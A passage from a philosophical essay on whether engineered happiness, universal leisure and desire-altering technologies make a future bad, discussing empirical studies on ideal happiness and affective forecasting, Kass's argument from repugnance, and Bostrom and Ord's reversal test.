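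The underground man also assumes that the wish to rebel will survive. An AI or a clinic that could install desires could also remove this one, and he would then be content. Lost agency is therefore a good explanation of the unease about installed desires, Huxley's conditioned citizens and the AI told to satisfy everyone. It doesn't explain why many people refuse a harmless pill they could choose for themselves. It explains unease about a post-instrumental world, where people can do as they like, only if agency includes making a difference to something important. The complaint would then be that people have nothing left to strive for.

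### Suspicion, and people with other values

Some of the unease is distrust of whoever runs the system, which is often the most practical of these worries. This distrust explains why soma seems worse when a government supplies it than when a pharmacy does, and why universal leisure seems less attractive when a few families own the machines. Philosophers can stipulate that the machine never breaks and the AI means well, but readers who have learned to be wary of such promises may not be able to accept that premise. Yudkowsky suggests relying on stable rules that are the same for everyone rather than on a benevolent power that manages individual lives.

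Distrust doesn't explain why people are troubled by the mother who takes a pill to stop missing her son, since nobody deceives her or profits from it, and she makes the decision herself. They are probably troubled because she no longer cares about something they think is worth caring about. The same explanation fits the silent musician and the Brand-New Life. It doesn't fit universal leisure, where a carpenter still wants to make tables, or the experience machine, whose users can keep all their old values. The machine fails users who still want to write a real novel, because it gives them only the experience of writing one.

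We can't condemn a future just because its values differ from ours, though, or every generation could rightly condemn its grandchildren. The grandchildren will presumably have argued with their parents, tried things out and changed their minds for reasons, some good and some bad. An AI that gives people new desires because they are easy to satisfy isn't responding to any reason for having those desires. The musician's silence also contains much less than her music did, and we can say so without assuming that our own tastes are correct.

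None of these explanations fits all seven cases. A future seems worst when several apply at once, as they do in Huxley's London, where the state chooses people's desires, gives them drugs to relieve discontent and bans books that might make them doubt it. Universal leisure raises fewer objections, and a society could answer some of them with secure rights and plenty of shared activities, such as choirs.

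### How much happiness people say they want

Many people don't seem to want unlimited happiness, even when nobody mentions machines or governments. In the first study of *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine places, including Peru, Russia, Japan and the United States, how much health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem they would choose if they could have any level. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum).

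The answers were mostly between 70 and 80, according to the journal's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life* (2018). Many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. On average they wanted to live to 90. Even with an imagined pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median ideal lifespan was only 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, a score that about 2 per cent of people reach.

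People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan chose lower levels of every personal good than people elsewhere. The researchers had predicted this because they classed these cultures as "holistic", meaning that they emphasise change and how opposites depend on each other. A second study in 27 countries produced a similar pattern, with 5,650 participants according to the press release and 6,239 according to the abstract. In that study, people in the Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist but not holistic in this sense, answered like those in the other non-holistic countries. Cultures did not differ in the levels they wanted of goods for society as a whole, such as equality of opportunity or national security.

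Hornsey concludes that people want about three quarters of a good thing and that their idea of perfection includes some darker experiences. The happiness ratings are hard to interpret because happiness has no agreed units. Somebody who answers 75 out of 100 may want some sadness in her life, or may take 100 to mean a kind of mania. Age does have units, but the answers about it look suspiciously close to what people already expect, since an ideal of 90 is only slightly above present life expectancy. When offered eternal youth, people chose 120, and fear of growing frail can't explain why they didn't choose longer. Perhaps they thought of outliving their friends, or started from an ordinary lifespan and added a bit.

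If people want some sadness, constant bliss would fall short of their ideal even if the scheme providing it were perfectly run and entirely voluntary. But if they were mainly adjusting upwards from what they know, we can learn little from their answers about how they would judge such a life once they were living it.

### Mistakes about how we will feel

People also systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, according to evidence mentioned in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). This could make them too afraid of losing their jobs to machines and too hopeful about winning the lottery.

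A 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman suggests one reason. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California. The two groups were equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. When the students compared the regions, they thought about the weather, which doesn't matter much on most days. Someone imagining a life without work may make the same kind of mistake, thinking mostly about the missing job and hardly at all about the rest of her day, such as lunch with her sister.

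Jason Riis and colleagues reported a more striking error in 2005. For a week, 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people of similar backgrounds repeatedly recorded their mood on handheld computers. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group, although healthy people expected to be much less happy on dialysis. This is a good reason to doubt outsiders who are sure that a way of life must be miserable. But it doesn't show that the patients lost nothing when their kidneys failed, and many patients have major surgery to get off dialysis.

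These errors weaken the case against universal leisure and the post-instrumental world, because much of that case is a prediction that people would be bored or sad. They matter much less for the silence treatment. The musician may accept that she would love the silence and still refuse it, in which case she isn't wrong about how she would feel.

### Repugnance and the reversal test

The American bioethicist Leon Kass thought people should sometimes trust their revulsion even when they can't justify it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, he gave the examples of incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh. The risk of birth defects is too weak a reason to show what is wrong with incest, and most people would still be horrified if there were no risk. Kass concluded that revulsion can express an understanding that people can't fully put into words.

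Kass admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. The main difficulty for his view is that many people once felt the same disgust at marriages between black and white people, and they too would have said that it went deeper than reasons. Kass needs a way to tell wise revulsion from prejudice other than the feeling itself.

Bostrom and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher, proposed a test for some of these reactions. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity should consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

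Bostrom and Ord apply their reversal test to the position of the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not favour making lives shorter. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council therefore needed to argue that the present maximum lifespan is about right.

The test works in the same way on a pill that makes everybody slightly more cheerful. Suppose a critic thinks such a pill would do more harm than good:

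1. She would presumably also object to a pill that made everybody slightly gloomier.
2. So she must explain why the present average mood is better than either alternative.
3. She can't easily appeal to evolution, which favours moods that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they made life go well.
4. She can appeal to the cost of changing or to unknown risks, such as cheerful people taking fewer precautions.

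Bostrom and Ord have a second test for answers like the last one, the double reversal test. Imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and makes everyone gloomier, and doctors offset it with a safe, permanent treatment. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so people's mood will rise above its old level. If the critic would not put the chemical back, the costs and risks of a more cheerful population can't worry her very much, and her objection to the pill looks like attachment to the present level of cheerfulness.

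The test is less decisive about constant bliss, partly because constant bliss is such a large change. Bostrom and Ord make this point about large changes in a footnote, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose average mood can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and is now 5, the best level is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and mood is worse the further it is from the best level. A rise of 0.2 and a fall of 0.2 would both make things worse only if the best level is between 4.9 and 5.1, which has a probability of 2 per cent. A rise of 4 and a fall of 4 would both make things worse if the best level is between 3 and 7, which has a probability of 40 per cent. Somebody who opposes both large changes is therefore making a much more plausible claim than somebody who opposes both small ones.

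Constant bliss would also change how closely people's feelings follow events. A critic can pass the test by saying she wants feelings to follow events more closely than they do now. Someone who shares Moller's regret that widows and widowers recover so quickly might say this. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar defence to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. A critic who objects to change in either direction can argue that people who respond too little lose touch with their lives and those who respond too much can't cope. That is a reason to expect the best level to be somewhere in between, but not to expect it to be exactly today's level.

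Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. The test is little help with several of the seven cases, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down. There is no opposite of exchanging one's friends for new ones or of moving from the world into a simulation.

Kass's revulsion is therefore least reliable when it concerns a little more of something people already have. It deserves more weight when changing one detail of the case removes it. People who dislike the mother's pill would probably not mind one that let her sleep at night and still love her son, which suggests they object to the loss of love, not to the drug. If nobody can find such a detail after trying hard, the revulsion may just be a reaction to something new.

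### Whether to believe the inhabitants

James thought outsiders were generally poor judges of other people's lives. In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, he argues that everyone feels the importance of their own duties but can't feel that of other people's, and he compares this to a dog's indifference to literature and our indifference to bones under hedges. On this view, people living in a post-scarcity society know things about it that a visitor doesn't, and if they say they are content, the visitor should probably believe them.

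Contentment is evidence of a good life only if people would be less likely to feel it in a bad one. Suppose 90 per cent of people are content in good societies and 30 per cent in bad ones, and a visitor initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular society is good. If he meets one contented person at random, he should raise that estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If a drug makes 99 per cent of people content in either kind of society, meeting a contented person should leave his estimate at 50 per cent.

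His own recoil is also weak evidence, even if he knows that the inhabitants' contentment is no evidence at all. If visitors recoil from 80 per cent of bad futures and, because good futures are strange, from 60 per cent of good ones, his recoil should raise his estimate that this one is bad only from 50 to 57 per cent.

The inhabitants' judgment of their own lives is better evidence in some of these futures than in others. A society can have universal leisure without anyone interfering with how people judge their lives. If they have education, a free press and the chance to take up demanding work, and still say they are happy, that should count for more than a visitor's gloomy expectations. The same is true of a post-instrumental world in which nobody has altered people's minds. But where the arrangement itself produces the approval, as the complacency pill does, we need other evidence.

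Mill's account of his depression suggests a way to test whether the inhabitants' contentment is well founded. His father had taught him that education should attach pleasure to whatever benefits people generally, and pain to whatever harms them. Mill came to think there was something "artificial and casual" about pleasures instilled by praise and blame, and that the habit of analysing one's feelings would wear them away. A visitor could tell the inhabitants how their contentment came about and see whether it lasted. It would be a bad sign if it collapsed, but if it survived, that might only show that the treatment was strong. Some of the conditioning of Huxley's citizens might withstand any argument, and that wouldn't make it wiser than the rest.

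The visitor could also ask people who have lived both ways. A former smoker wanted to lose his craving while he had it and is glad to be without it now, so there is little reason to doubt his judgment. The musician's judgment would change with her desires. If the AI restored her love of music for a month, she would be appalled by her life without it, and if the AI then removed that love again, she would be perfectly content. Asking her more often wouldn't help, so he would have to consider what music had given her, such as skill, company and beauty, and whether anything in her life without it was worth as much.
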